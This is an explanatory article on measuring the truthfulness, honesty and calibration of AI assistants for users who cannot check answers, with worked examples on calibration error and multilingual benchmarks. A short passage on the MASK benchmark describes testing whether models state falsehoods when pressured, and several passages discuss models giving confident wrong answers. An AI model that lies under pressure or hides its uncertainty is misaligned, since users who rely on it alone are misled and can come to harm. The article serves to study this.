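# Truthfulness of AI assistants for users with no independent way to check answers

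## What truthfulness, honesty and calibration mean in tests of AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer factual questions in many languages, and some users have nowhere else to look. A parent in northern Nigeria might ask, in Hausa, what to give a small child with a fever. The parent reads little English, the nearest clinic is a day away, and a search in Hausa finds nothing useful. If the assistant's answer is wrong, the parent will probably find out only from what happens to the child. How should tests of honesty and calibration account for users like this parent, whose only way to check an answer is to ask the assistant again? Should a false answer to this parent count more heavily than the same answer to someone who would have caught the error?

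Researchers disagree about what several of these terms mean, so readers can learn little from a test score unless they know which meaning the test's makers intended.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness means saying what is true and avoiding what is false, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty means saying what one believes and not leading others to believe what one thinks is false. A tester can check truthfulness by comparing an answer with the facts. Honesty is harder to check because the tester has to find out what the speaker believes and compare the answer with that.

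Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote the distinction out in logic. They added a third property, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are all correct. For every statement $S$:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$
$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

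A system that states only what it believes, and believes only what is true, states only what is true. If some of its beliefs are false, it can make honest mistakes. Suppose a model learned most of what it believes about malaria from old web pages that recommend chloroquine. When a parent says their child has tested positive for malaria, the model recommends chloroquine. The answer is honest because it matches what the model learned in training, but it is wrong. Nigerian national guidance prohibits the drug for falciparum malaria, the deadliest form, as Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, a study of clinical answers in English and Hausa.

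A model can also be right by luck. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses September 10. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct. If it is correct, a grader gives it the same mark as an answer the model knew.

Factual accuracy is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. It is the usual proxy for truthfulness, but the two can differ. Under the definitions in *Truthful AI*, a system with no beliefs that never makes a statement is perfectly truthful, honest and undeluded, but its accuracy on any test is zero. Evans and colleagues therefore pair truthfulness with a second aim of raising the chance that a system will state a truth when someone asks for it.

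Testing whether a model is honest requires a way to determine what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The researchers start from a proposition with a known truth value, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and separately give it a task in which a false figure would be convenient. They measure honesty by comparing the answer under pressure with the neutral answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the facts, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

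The method works only where a stable neutral answer exists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Evans and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring truthfulness as a standard. They also worried that a training process that rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood may produce a system that sincerely believes the falsehood.

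*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes false answers caused by failures of capability from those caused by dishonesty. The difference is important to whoever has to repair the model, but a false answer about a child's fever can do the same harm in either case.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer $y$ as honest if the system considers it at least as probable as every alternative $\hat{y}$, that is, if $\Pr(Y=y) \ge \Pr(Y=\hat{y})$. This definition still allows some misleading answers. In the birthday case, if the model considers all 365 days equally likely, any date counts as honest. Yet a person who reads "September 10" with no qualification will assume that the assistant knows. To catch that kind of misleading answer, a tester needs to know how probable the model considered its answer, as well as which answer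 it considered most probable.

Some researchers treat calibration as part of honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists one definition that covers truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge together, while *Truthful AI* places calibration under "broad" truthfulness. Separate names make measurement clearer, because a model can improve on one of these properties and get worse on another.

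### Calibration

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and states 80% confidence in each answer. If eight answers are right, the assistant is calibrated, because its confidence matches the share of right answers. If only six are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The same rule applies at every level of confidence. For example, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that predictions at 0.3 should come true 30% of the time.

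(Ten answers are far too few to judge by. A perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right about one time in eight, purely by chance. Real tests need hundreds of questions, which is a problem in languages where hardly any test questions exist.)

Researchers can get the confidence figure by asking the model for it or by computing it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next pieces of text. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to give a number from 0 to 100 with each answer. Stated confidence is available for any model, but it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Computing confidence requires access that companies often withhold. The parent in Nigeria normally sees neither number, only a sentence that sounds more or less sure.

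To sum up calibration over a whole test, researchers mostly use expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those distances, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

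Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $B$ is the number of bins. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that without the weights, a bin of three answers would count as much as a bin of three hundred.

Here is a small case with 20 answers, which fall into two bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Distance | Weight | Weight × distance |
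|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 15 points | 0.6 | 9 points |
| 50% | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 0.4 | 5 points |

The ECE is 9 + 5 = 14 points. The formula uses absolute distances, so the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. This model is overconfident when it is nearly sure and underconfident when it is in doubt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. In the example, average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 70%. The signed gap is only +4 points because the two errors largely cancel out.

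In the same example, putting all 20 answers into a single bin lowers the ECE from 14 points to 4, with no change in the model. This sensitivity to the number of bins is a known weakness of ECE, and papers choose different numbers. *ConfidenceBench* uses ten, while *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen. ECE figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

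A low ECE can also make a model's confidence seem more useful than it is, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. A model that gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and attaches 95% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the five wrong answers because it is the same for all 100. Where errors are dangerous, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) suggests looking at maximum calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, as well as the average. In the table above, the maximum calibration error would be 15 points.

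### Abstention, refusal and hedging

Good calibration helps a user only if it changes what the assistant says. An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because it is unsure, for example by saying "I don't know the right dose for a child of that weight." It refuses when it declines for some other reason, such as a safety rule against advice on doses. It hedges when it answers but marks the answer as uncertain, with wording like "I think" or "probably".

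An abstention and a refusal can look alike to the parent, since both end without an answer. But an abstention means that the model has no reliable answer, so rephrasing the question is unlikely to help. After a refusal, the parent can't tell whether the model has one.

Published work does not follow this vocabulary. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses "refusal" both when a model lacks knowledge and when it declines for safety reasons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention" for both, and also for cases where the question itself is ambiguous. *ConfidenceBench* counts any response without a readable choice among the four options as a refusal, so a model that cites copyright and one that admits uncertainty are counted the same way. Comparing refusal rates across papers therefore requires checking what each one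 counts as a refusal.

Tests also differ in how they treat hedges. Ren and colleagues instructed their automated grader to treat phrases like "some people say" as giving no clear answer. A grader that looks only for the correct fact would count "it's chloroquine" and "I think it's chloroquine, but ask a nurse" as the same mistake, even though the parent might well act differently on the two.

Plain accuracy also treats abstentions as errors, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI illustrated the consequence with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy, with 24% of its answers correct, but it answered 75% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

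The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, but it also gives 49 more false answers per hundred questions. A person who looks everything up anyway would lose some time to those answers, while the parent could end up acting on any of them. Ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because only an attempted answer can score. Scoring rules that penalize errors remove that incentive, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

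### Low-resource languages and parallel items

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Hausa, for example, has 94 million first- and second-language speakers, according to *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues, 2026). Yet W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of the websites whose language is known use Hausa. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists the file sizes for CC-100, an older collection of web text for training language models. The English file is 82 gigabytes, more than 1,300 times the size of the 61-megabyte Hausa file.

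Specialised text is even scarcer. To improve a speech recogniser, Ankeli and colleagues collected 777 Hausa articles from the health sections of two international broadcasters, the BBC and Deutsche Welle. More must exist elsewhere, but that is not many for a language with so many speakers.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a language low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 research papers, found definitions based on the amount of data, the number of speakers or trained linguists, the available software, political and economic history, and how much say speakers have in what developers build. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticizes researchers for applying the label even to work on Arabic, Bengali and Chinese. *ABAQUS* (2026) surveys more recent attempts at measurement, which sort languages into classes, give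 each language a score, or briefly profile its speakers and text.

A shortage of training text and a shortage of test data are also separate problems. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that a language may have billions of words of raw text and still lack a reliable test set for a particular medical task. Nobody could then tell whether a model serves speakers of that language well or badly.

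Even when test sets exist in two languages, their scores may not be comparable. If the Hausa test consists of school examination questions and the English test consists of pub trivia, a difference in accuracy could come from the model or from the questions. The usual remedy is to use parallel items, which are the same questions in several languages, so that difficulty stays roughly constant. A model's accuracy gap is the difference between its accuracy in one language and its accuracy in another, usually English.

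Parallel items allow the same comparison for confidence. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 items right in English with an average confidence of 90%, and 80 of the same 100 right in Hausa with an average confidence of 87%. Its accuracy is 10 points lower in Hausa, but its confidence is only 3 points lower. The model has no overall overconfidence in English but is 7 points overconfident in Hausa, so a Hausa speaker who trusts its tone will trust it too much.

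Parallel items don't fully solve the problem, because most are translations, and a translator can make a question harder by garbling it or easier by simplifying its wording. Translated questions also cover the topics their original writers chose, which may not include the remedies sold in a market in Kano. Locally written tests cover such topics better, but their difficulty varies between languages, so Du and colleagues left them out of their comparisons with English.

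## What it means to have no independent check

A gap in accuracy between languages does the most harm to people who cannot tell which answers are wrong. An independent check is a way to test an answer without relying on the same assistant or the material it learned from. It can be a nurse, a printed handbook, the user's own knowledge or a quick experiment. A sole-source user is someone who has the assistant but no independent check for a particular question.

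The catch rate, $c$, is the chance that a user notices a wrong answer before acting on it. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. Users who catch three in four errors ($c = 0.75$) will act on 5 wrong answers, while users who catch none will act on all 20. The developer would have to raise accuracy from 80% to 95% to give users who catch none the same protection.

How often people catch errors depends on the question as well as the person. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports at least three confirmed errors in a sample of 100 chatbot replies to teachers in Sierra Leone. One reply stated that English has no two-letter words and then listed some in the next sentence, so a teacher could catch the error by reading on. Another wrongly rejected a simple Excel formula, which a teacher with a computer could test by typing it in. The third named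 the Dead Sea as the saltiest body of water on Earth, and most people would need a reference work to correct that.

A user who can check answers may still have a low catch rate, for example because they own medical books but never open them. A sole-source user can sometimes catch an error by asking the assistant the same question twice, since two incompatible answers can't both be right. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the assistant is right, because it may have repeated its mistake.

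### What a check requires

To check an answer, a person needs a second source, access to it, the skill to judge it, and enough time before acting.

There may be no second source to check an answer against. Little text exists in Hausa, and for some local matters, such as a remedy sold in one market, reliable information may not exist in any language.

Even when a source exists, the user may be unable to reach it. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (Choi, Garrod and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop for 1,000 primary school teachers in Sierra Leone at which only about half had WhatsApp numbers, and many had no data or an uncharged phone. An assistant can also be easier to reach than the web. Björkegren and colleagues note that in some countries mobile operators include basic versions of Facebook and WhatsApp free in a data bundle. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and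 LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 of 48 teachers surveyed in Cameroon named Meta AI, which is built into those two apps, as their main AI tool. "It's already there," one teacher explained. A web page is also no use to someone who cannot read, or cannot read the language it is in.

Even users who can read both an answer and a second source may lack the skill to tell which is right. The Cameroonian teachers worried that people new to AI would be misled by answers that look correct but do not suit the local situation.

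Finally, a check is useful only if it comes in time. The staff at a clinic a day's journey away may know what to give a feverish child, but the parent has to decide tonight.

These requirements multiply. Suppose a second source exists for 90% of a user's questions. The user can reach it in half of those cases, can judge it correctly in 80% of the cases where they reach it, and has time to do so in half of what remains. If the user always makes the effort, and spots no errors unaided, the catch rate is

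$$c = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.18$$

If free data made every source reachable, $c$ would double to 0.36, but the user would still act on nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

### Trusting a source that one cannot test

Almost everyone relies on sources they cannot test. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) described a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim, could not do it, cannot assess the evidence, and may not understand it. Hardwig argued that this layperson can still believe the claim rationally if they have good reason to think the expert has good reason to believe it. People who tried to settle everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

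So the parent in Nigeria is not foolish just for relying on a source whose reasons they cannot follow. But Hardwig grants that rational deference is impossible for someone with no way to find out who the experts are. A patient who doubts a doctor can ask other physicians about that doctor. Hardwig points out that this only adds more experts to the chain, and the patient still depends on them. Even so, the patient might learn that the doctor is bad, whereas the parent has nobody to ask.

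*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers the related problem of a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use. A sole-source user is worse off because they have only one supposed expert.

A novice who cannot assess two experts' technical claims may still notice that one rebuts every point and the other has no reply. A user with only one assistant's answer cannot make this comparison. The user can ask the assistant to argue against its own answer, but then the same system supplies both sides. The user is left to judge how the answer is written, and assistants write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, because polish can make a skilled debater seem better informed than they are.

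By definition, these users have no other experts to confirm an answer. Goldman's next kind of evidence is appraisal by people qualified to rate experts, including formal credentials. Assistants have something like credentials in their benchmark scores, but an English score is weak evidence about answers in Hausa, and few parents will see scores in either language. The people who build an assistant or decide where to offer it can use the scores. A good Hausa test is therefore a check they can make on the parent's behalf, and it may be the only check anyone makes.

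Evidence of bias is easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A parent may well know that a company runs the assistant and wants people to keep using it. That is a reason for general caution, but it won't help the parent pick out the one wrong dose.

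Goldman thinks that past track records may be the novice's best evidence, and a user with no other source still has some of this evidence. Only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether they were right. Similarly, a farmer can see whether the crop survived after following the assistant's advice, but only after taking the risk. Single results are also ambiguous, since many fevers pass whatever the parent gives. Goldman's test is whether treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, and a family with one sick child has no second case to compare. A run of good answers about maize is also weak evidence that the assistant will be right about doses of medicine.

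### Second sources that share the same errors

A user who finds a second source may still gain nothing from it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, a thousand followers who agree add no evidence.

The argument is a short piece of probability. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X(H)$ and $Y(H)$ mean that sources $X$ and $Y$ both endorse it. A novice who hears both should multiply the odds on $H$ by

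$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the evidence from $X$ alone, and the right-hand fraction is what $Y$ adds. If $Y$ is equally likely to follow $X$ whether $X$ is right or wrong, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and $Y$ adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

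Suppose a parent starts with even odds on a claim about a medicine, and the assistant endorses such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% when they are false. Its endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the parent's confidence to 80%. If a second chatbot agrees with the assistant 90% of the time, whether or not the assistant is right, the parent should stay at 80% after either answer. A nurse who agrees with the assistant 90% of the time when it is right, but only 30% when it is wrong, is more useful. The nurse's agreement raises the parent's confidence to 92%, and disagreement lowers it to 36%, low enough to stop them giving the medicine.

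Real chatbots from different companies probably fall between the follower and the nurse. They differ in design and training, but they learned from much of the same text.

Large models learn from so much of the public web that few web pages would count as independent checks under a strict definition. A page from the training data is still a partial check, because it can expose errors that the model introduced, though not errors that the model copied from it. If web pages give the right dose of a drug and the assistant garbles it, those pages will expose the error. But if the assistant recommends chloroquine because old web pages do, any of those pages will confirm the mistake. The user cannot know beforehand which sort of error they face.

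In many smaller languages, a web search may offer little independent check on an assistant's answer. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) reports that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages for which translation software exists. A limited look at their origins suggested that many were bulk translations of low-quality English pages, probably written to earn advertising money. If a reader checks the assistant's answer against such a page, both may come from the same English text.

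Wikipedia, an obvious place to look things up, has the same problem in some languages. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) ran every non-English edition through filters meant for messy web text. The filters removed a large share, including text in the wrong language, placeholder articles and pages by bots. An audit in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) as largely the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool. In most European editions the share was 7% or less. Flagged articles are less likely to contain anything that the English edition lacks, though they are not necessarily wrong, and the audit identified bots only by their usernames.

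Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. The language has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed over two decades, according to the decision in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Machine translators and, later, AI tools produced articles that were often nonsense. When Kenneth Wehr took over the site, he began by deleting almost everything, according to the MIT Technology Review article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Wikimedia's language committee later accepted a proposal to close the edition.

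Newer translation tools have not removed the problem. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that editors restricted some paid translators after finding that their AI translations had added false material. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so an assistant can repeat such an error, and its answer will then seem correct to a user who checks it against the same page.

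Some non-English sources do add something new. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) found that the 35 non-English editions cite 2.3 million research publications that the English edition does not. Larger editions tended to cite a higher proportion of works that no other edition cites, so readers who already have more to read get most of the benefit.

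### What teachers in Sierra Leone would otherwise have

An assistant that makes many errors may still be better than anything else available to the user. The fallback, $F$, is the value of what a user is left with if the assistant says it does not know. Björkegren and colleagues compared an assistant with one possible fallback, web search. They analysed 40,350 queries that 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and was free to the teachers. About 69% of conversations sought facts or explanations of concepts, which a search engine should handle well.

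But few of the teachers searched the web. In a survey of one group, 91% used WhatsApp daily, but only 3% searched the web daily to help with teaching, and 25% at least monthly. To see what search would have given them, the researchers submitted a random eighth of the opening queries to Google's Sierra Leonean site from a connection in Freetown, with browser settings that mimicked a cheap phone. Only 2.2% of the results came from Sierra Leonean web addresses. Loading an average result used 2,499 kilobytes of data, 3,107 times as much as an average AI reply.

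At local prices, that comes to about a quarter of a US cent per page. This cost matters because GDP per person was about $509 a year and a proper check means opening several pages. Connections were also slow. For 74% of the queries, a language model judged that one of the top five results contained most of the main ideas in the AI reply. So in most cases a second source existed, but the teachers lacked a practical way to use it.

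The researchers also recruited 25 teachers from around the world to rate responses to 100 of the queries. Each rater saw ten queries, each with either the chatbot's reply or the text of a search result, and did not know which it was. Raters found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's replies and 31% of the search results. They also rated the chatbot's replies more relevant and more helpful.

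The gap is large, but it rests on only about 250 ratings, roughly a third of them of search results. The figures also count errors that raters noticed or thought they noticed, and raters miss some errors. Some marked a search result down for being irrelevant, such as a page about "affect" returned for a query about "effect". The experiment also compared one search result with one AI reply, whereas people who search normally compare several pages, which is one way to catch errors.

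The study has other limits. The chatbot worked in English, the language in which models perform best, and 95% of the surveyed teachers named English as a main language at home. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, and a newer model correctly answered the three questions that had produced confirmed errors. The raters were not chosen for their knowledge of Sierra Leonean schools. Two of the six authors developed the chatbot and own shares in the company that built it, although the Columbia University researchers did the analysis.

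Search may not have been the teachers' fallback, since so few used it, although the survey took place after they had the chatbot, and five respondents said they had given up searching because of it. When the researchers asked where teachers found information about teaching, 77% named the chatbot, 68.5% books and 37% the internet. For many of them, then, the relevant comparison is between the chatbot and a textbook. A teacher with no books lacks the fallback and the way to catch errors that a good textbook gives another teacher, even if both send the same question and get the same reply.

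### Who counts as a sole-source user

A nurse in Kano who speaks Hausa and English might ask an assistant in Hausa which drug to give for malaria. The assistant may do badly in Hausa, but the nurse is not a sole-source user, because she or he can read the national guidelines in English and has the training to apply them. The same nurse might become one for a few minutes on a night shift, treating a child in convulsions with an assistant that works offline but no signal and no copy of the guidelines.

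A farmer who speaks only Hausa, with a radio and a clinic within reach, is a harder case. If the farmer asks about a child's fever, the clinic is an independent check, provided they can get there in time. If the nurse looks the question up on the same assistant, the check is weaker but still useful, because a trained person may reject an answer that a parent would accept. The clinic cannot help with a question about insects in the maize. The farmer cannot ask the radio questions, so it helps only if a programme happens to cover that pest. The farmer may well be a sole-source user for questions about the maize but not for questions about the fever.

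An English-speaking tenant in Ohio who has just received an eviction notice can read the law online for free, but may not know which provisions apply or how courts interpret them. A lawyer may cost too much, and the deadline may be days away. With no legal-aid office to call, this tenant is a sole-source user, even though English is the best-resourced language. Hardwig admits to a similar difficulty with studies of how mass media affect voters, since a philosopher might understand the studies without being competent to assess their merits.

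Links to sources do not necessarily give the user an independent check. Suppose an assistant answers in Hausa and cites three English pages to someone who reads only Hausa. Even if all three are accurate and independent of the assistant, the user cannot compare them with the answer. If the assistant translates them, the user is still relying on the assistant. A different translation tool would be better, and a relative who reads English would be better still. Without such help, the user might at most recognise the name of a health ministry in a web address, which is some evidence that a suitable source exists but not that the assistant reported it correctly.

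A low-resource language and the lack of a check often go together, because a shortage of text can make the assistant less reliable and leave fewer pages that would expose its errors. But if test makers gave Hausa scores extra weight to represent sole-source users, they would count the nurse, who has a check, and leave out the tenant, who speaks English and has none. Language is a good stand-in for a person's access to checks because it is much easier to record, but it can miss large differences in that access. Nearly all the teachers in Sierra Leone spoke English, and the researchers had to ask them to learn how many consulted books.

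## How benchmarks test factual accuracy in many languages

Developers can test an assistant on behalf of users who cannot check its answers. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A score indicates how accurate the assistant is for these users only if the questions and scoring resemble what they face. Many multilingual benchmarks began as English tests for comparing models.

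### Translated exams and truthfulness tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, computer science and elementary mathematics. Each question has four options, and the score is the percentage of questions a model gets right. In 2024 OpenAI released MMMLU, a version of the test that professional translators translated into 14 languages (Makaryan, 2024, *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*). The languages include Swahili, Bengali and Yoruba, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI tackles global language divide with massive multilingual AI dataset release*.

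The best models now do so well on MMMLU that it hardly separates them, and OpenAI called it saturated in *Introducing IndQA* (2025). But a high score can overstate how much a model knows, because the questions are multiple choice. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options will score 70% on average. The test also has no option for "I don't know", and users rarely supply a list of possible answers when they ask an assistant about something like a child's fever.

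*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger version that covers 42 languages, including Hausa. Professional translators corrected or wrote the text in 14 of them, volunteers worked on 11, and another 16 rely on machine translation.

The researchers also had 200 people review 2,850 of the English questions and mark those that need knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, which made up 28% of the sample. Among the questions that need geographical knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. Only 1.1% of the culture labels were for African cultures. A model's Hausa score on such a test therefore partly measures how well it answers questions about the United States.

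Medicine is less affected, since every sampled question in the "clinical knowledge" subject was free of local content. A translated version is therefore a reasonable test of general medicine, but it doesn't test what a national guideline recommends or what a rural clinic stocks. Singh and colleagues advise developers to report results on culturally sensitive questions separately, because the ranking of models changes more on those than on the rest. For quicker testing, Cohere's *Global MMLU* page offers a short version with about 6,000 human-verified items in 23 languages.

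Unlike most exam questions, the 817 English questions in TruthfulQA were designed around common misconceptions, such as the belief that chameleons change colour to match any background. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate them into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The team kept the American content so that the questions matched across languages, so the Basque version includes a question about US flag law.

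They then scored open models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families in two automatic ways. The multiple-choice measure compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false reference answers. For the other measure, the model writes its own answer and a second language model judges whether it is true. These are the averages for six models with chat training:

| Scoring | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
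|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Written answers, model as judge | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |

Basque scores 6 points below English on multiple choice but 21 points below on written answers, which are what users get. The researchers also marked 400 answers per language by hand, and the judge's scores matched their marks more closely than the multiple-choice scores did. The match was weaker in Basque than in English, so the Basque figure is less certain. Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe the differences between languages as smaller than expected, which fits Spanish better than Basque.

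The original scoring rule counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Models without chat training averaged 54.1 in Galician and 46.3 in English because they evaded more questions in Galician, not because they knew more. They gave informative answers 82% of the time in Galician, compared with 94% in English. An evasion is safer than a falsehood for someone who can't check, but a developer can't tell from a score that combines evasions with knowledge how often that person gets any help.

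In one example from the study, Gemma 2 27B was asked who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". In English, it answered that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. In Spanish, it simply named Woolf. The Basque answer was the least accurate and also had no hedge: it named the psychologist Abraham Maslow and tied the quotation to his theory of needs. It is a single case, but a test that only marks answers true or false would miss that the Spanish answer left out the uncertainty.

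### Questions written locally

Some test makers write questions from local knowledge. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) contains 938 short questions about Korean history, television, holidays and other subjects, each with a single definite answer. Korean annotators wrote the questions and kept only those that at least one of four strong commercial models got wrong.

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Ko and colleagues narrowed the last category by counting a response as incorrect if it claims that no record of something exists when there is one on the web. This rule is sensible for people without other sources, who might stop looking if told that no record exists.

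The best open model they tested, HCX SEED-14B from the Korean company Naver, answered 31.6% of the questions correctly and 62.3% incorrectly, and did not attempt 6.1%. Google's Gemma 3 27B attempted every question and got 28.3% right. The researchers also asked for a confidence figure with each answer. Gemma's expected calibration error was 70 points, which is what a model with the same accuracy would get if it reported 98% confidence in every answer.

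These figures don't mean that Korean users get false answers to most of their questions, since the annotators had filtered out the easy ones. They do show how little some scores reward a model for admitting ignorance. Ko and colleagues combine accuracy and abstention in an F-score, which works out as

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{asked} + \text{attempted}}$$

HCX SEED-14B's F-score is 63.2 / 193.9, or about 33%. If the model had abstained on every question it got wrong, it would have given no false answers, but its F-score would have risen only to 48%.

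*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 questions in each of 31 languages. For each language, the researchers took a passage from each of the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators rated each topic on a scale from local, such as a singer unknown outside Sweden, to global, such as YouTube, and the researchers dropped the global topics. Native speakers then wrote questions with one short answer, and other speakers tried to answer them. Questions were removed if these answers revealed an error or ambiguity.

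Professional translators put the local questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. This makes four measures possible:

- **Exact match** is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word, after some tidying of the output.
- **Gap** is the exact-match score in a model's best language minus the score in its worst.
- **Mother tongue effect** is the score on a language's local questions in that language, minus the score on the same questions in English.
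- **Locality effect** is the score on a language's local questions minus the score on questions translated into that language from English. (The paper's text reverses the sign at one point, but its table of definitions uses this version.)

Suppose a model answers 250 questions about Swedish singers, towns and politicians. It gets 75 right (30%) when the questions are in Swedish and 60 right (24%) when the same questions are in English. The mother tongue effect is the difference between these scores, +6 points, which means the model retrieves Swedish facts more easily in Swedish. If it got 42 questions right in both languages, then it got 33 right only in Swedish and 18 only in English. Of the 93 questions it got right in at least one language, it got 45% right in both.

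The real results were close to this. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, scored 34.4% on average, with a mother tongue effect of about +6 points. Of the questions it could answer correctly in English or the local language, it answered 46% correctly in both. A person who reads only one of the two languages cannot get the facts that the model gives only in the other.

Models did better on some languages' questions when asked in English. Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages when the questions were in the local language, but 4th when the same questions were in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest that the models' poor Bengali was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the questions. If so, only Bengali speakers who also know English could get better answers about Bengal by switching languages.

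The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst languages needs careful interpretation. It was 35 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 49 for GPT-4o. But the published scores are based on only 250 questions per language, so a score of about 34% has a standard error of 3 points. Across 31 languages, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 12 points even if the model were equally good in all of them. Some languages also received easier questions, and the researchers suspect this of Tagalog, which had the second-highest average. A small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate either, since the model with the smallest gap, 8 points, averaged 2.5%.

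The locality effect averaged less than 1 point for the three best models because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-4o's scores on local and translated questions differed by as much as 22 points in a single language. Switching between the two sets of questions changed the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models. Translated English questions may therefore be adequate for choosing between models, but a developer who uses them to decide which languages need work could pick the wrong ones.

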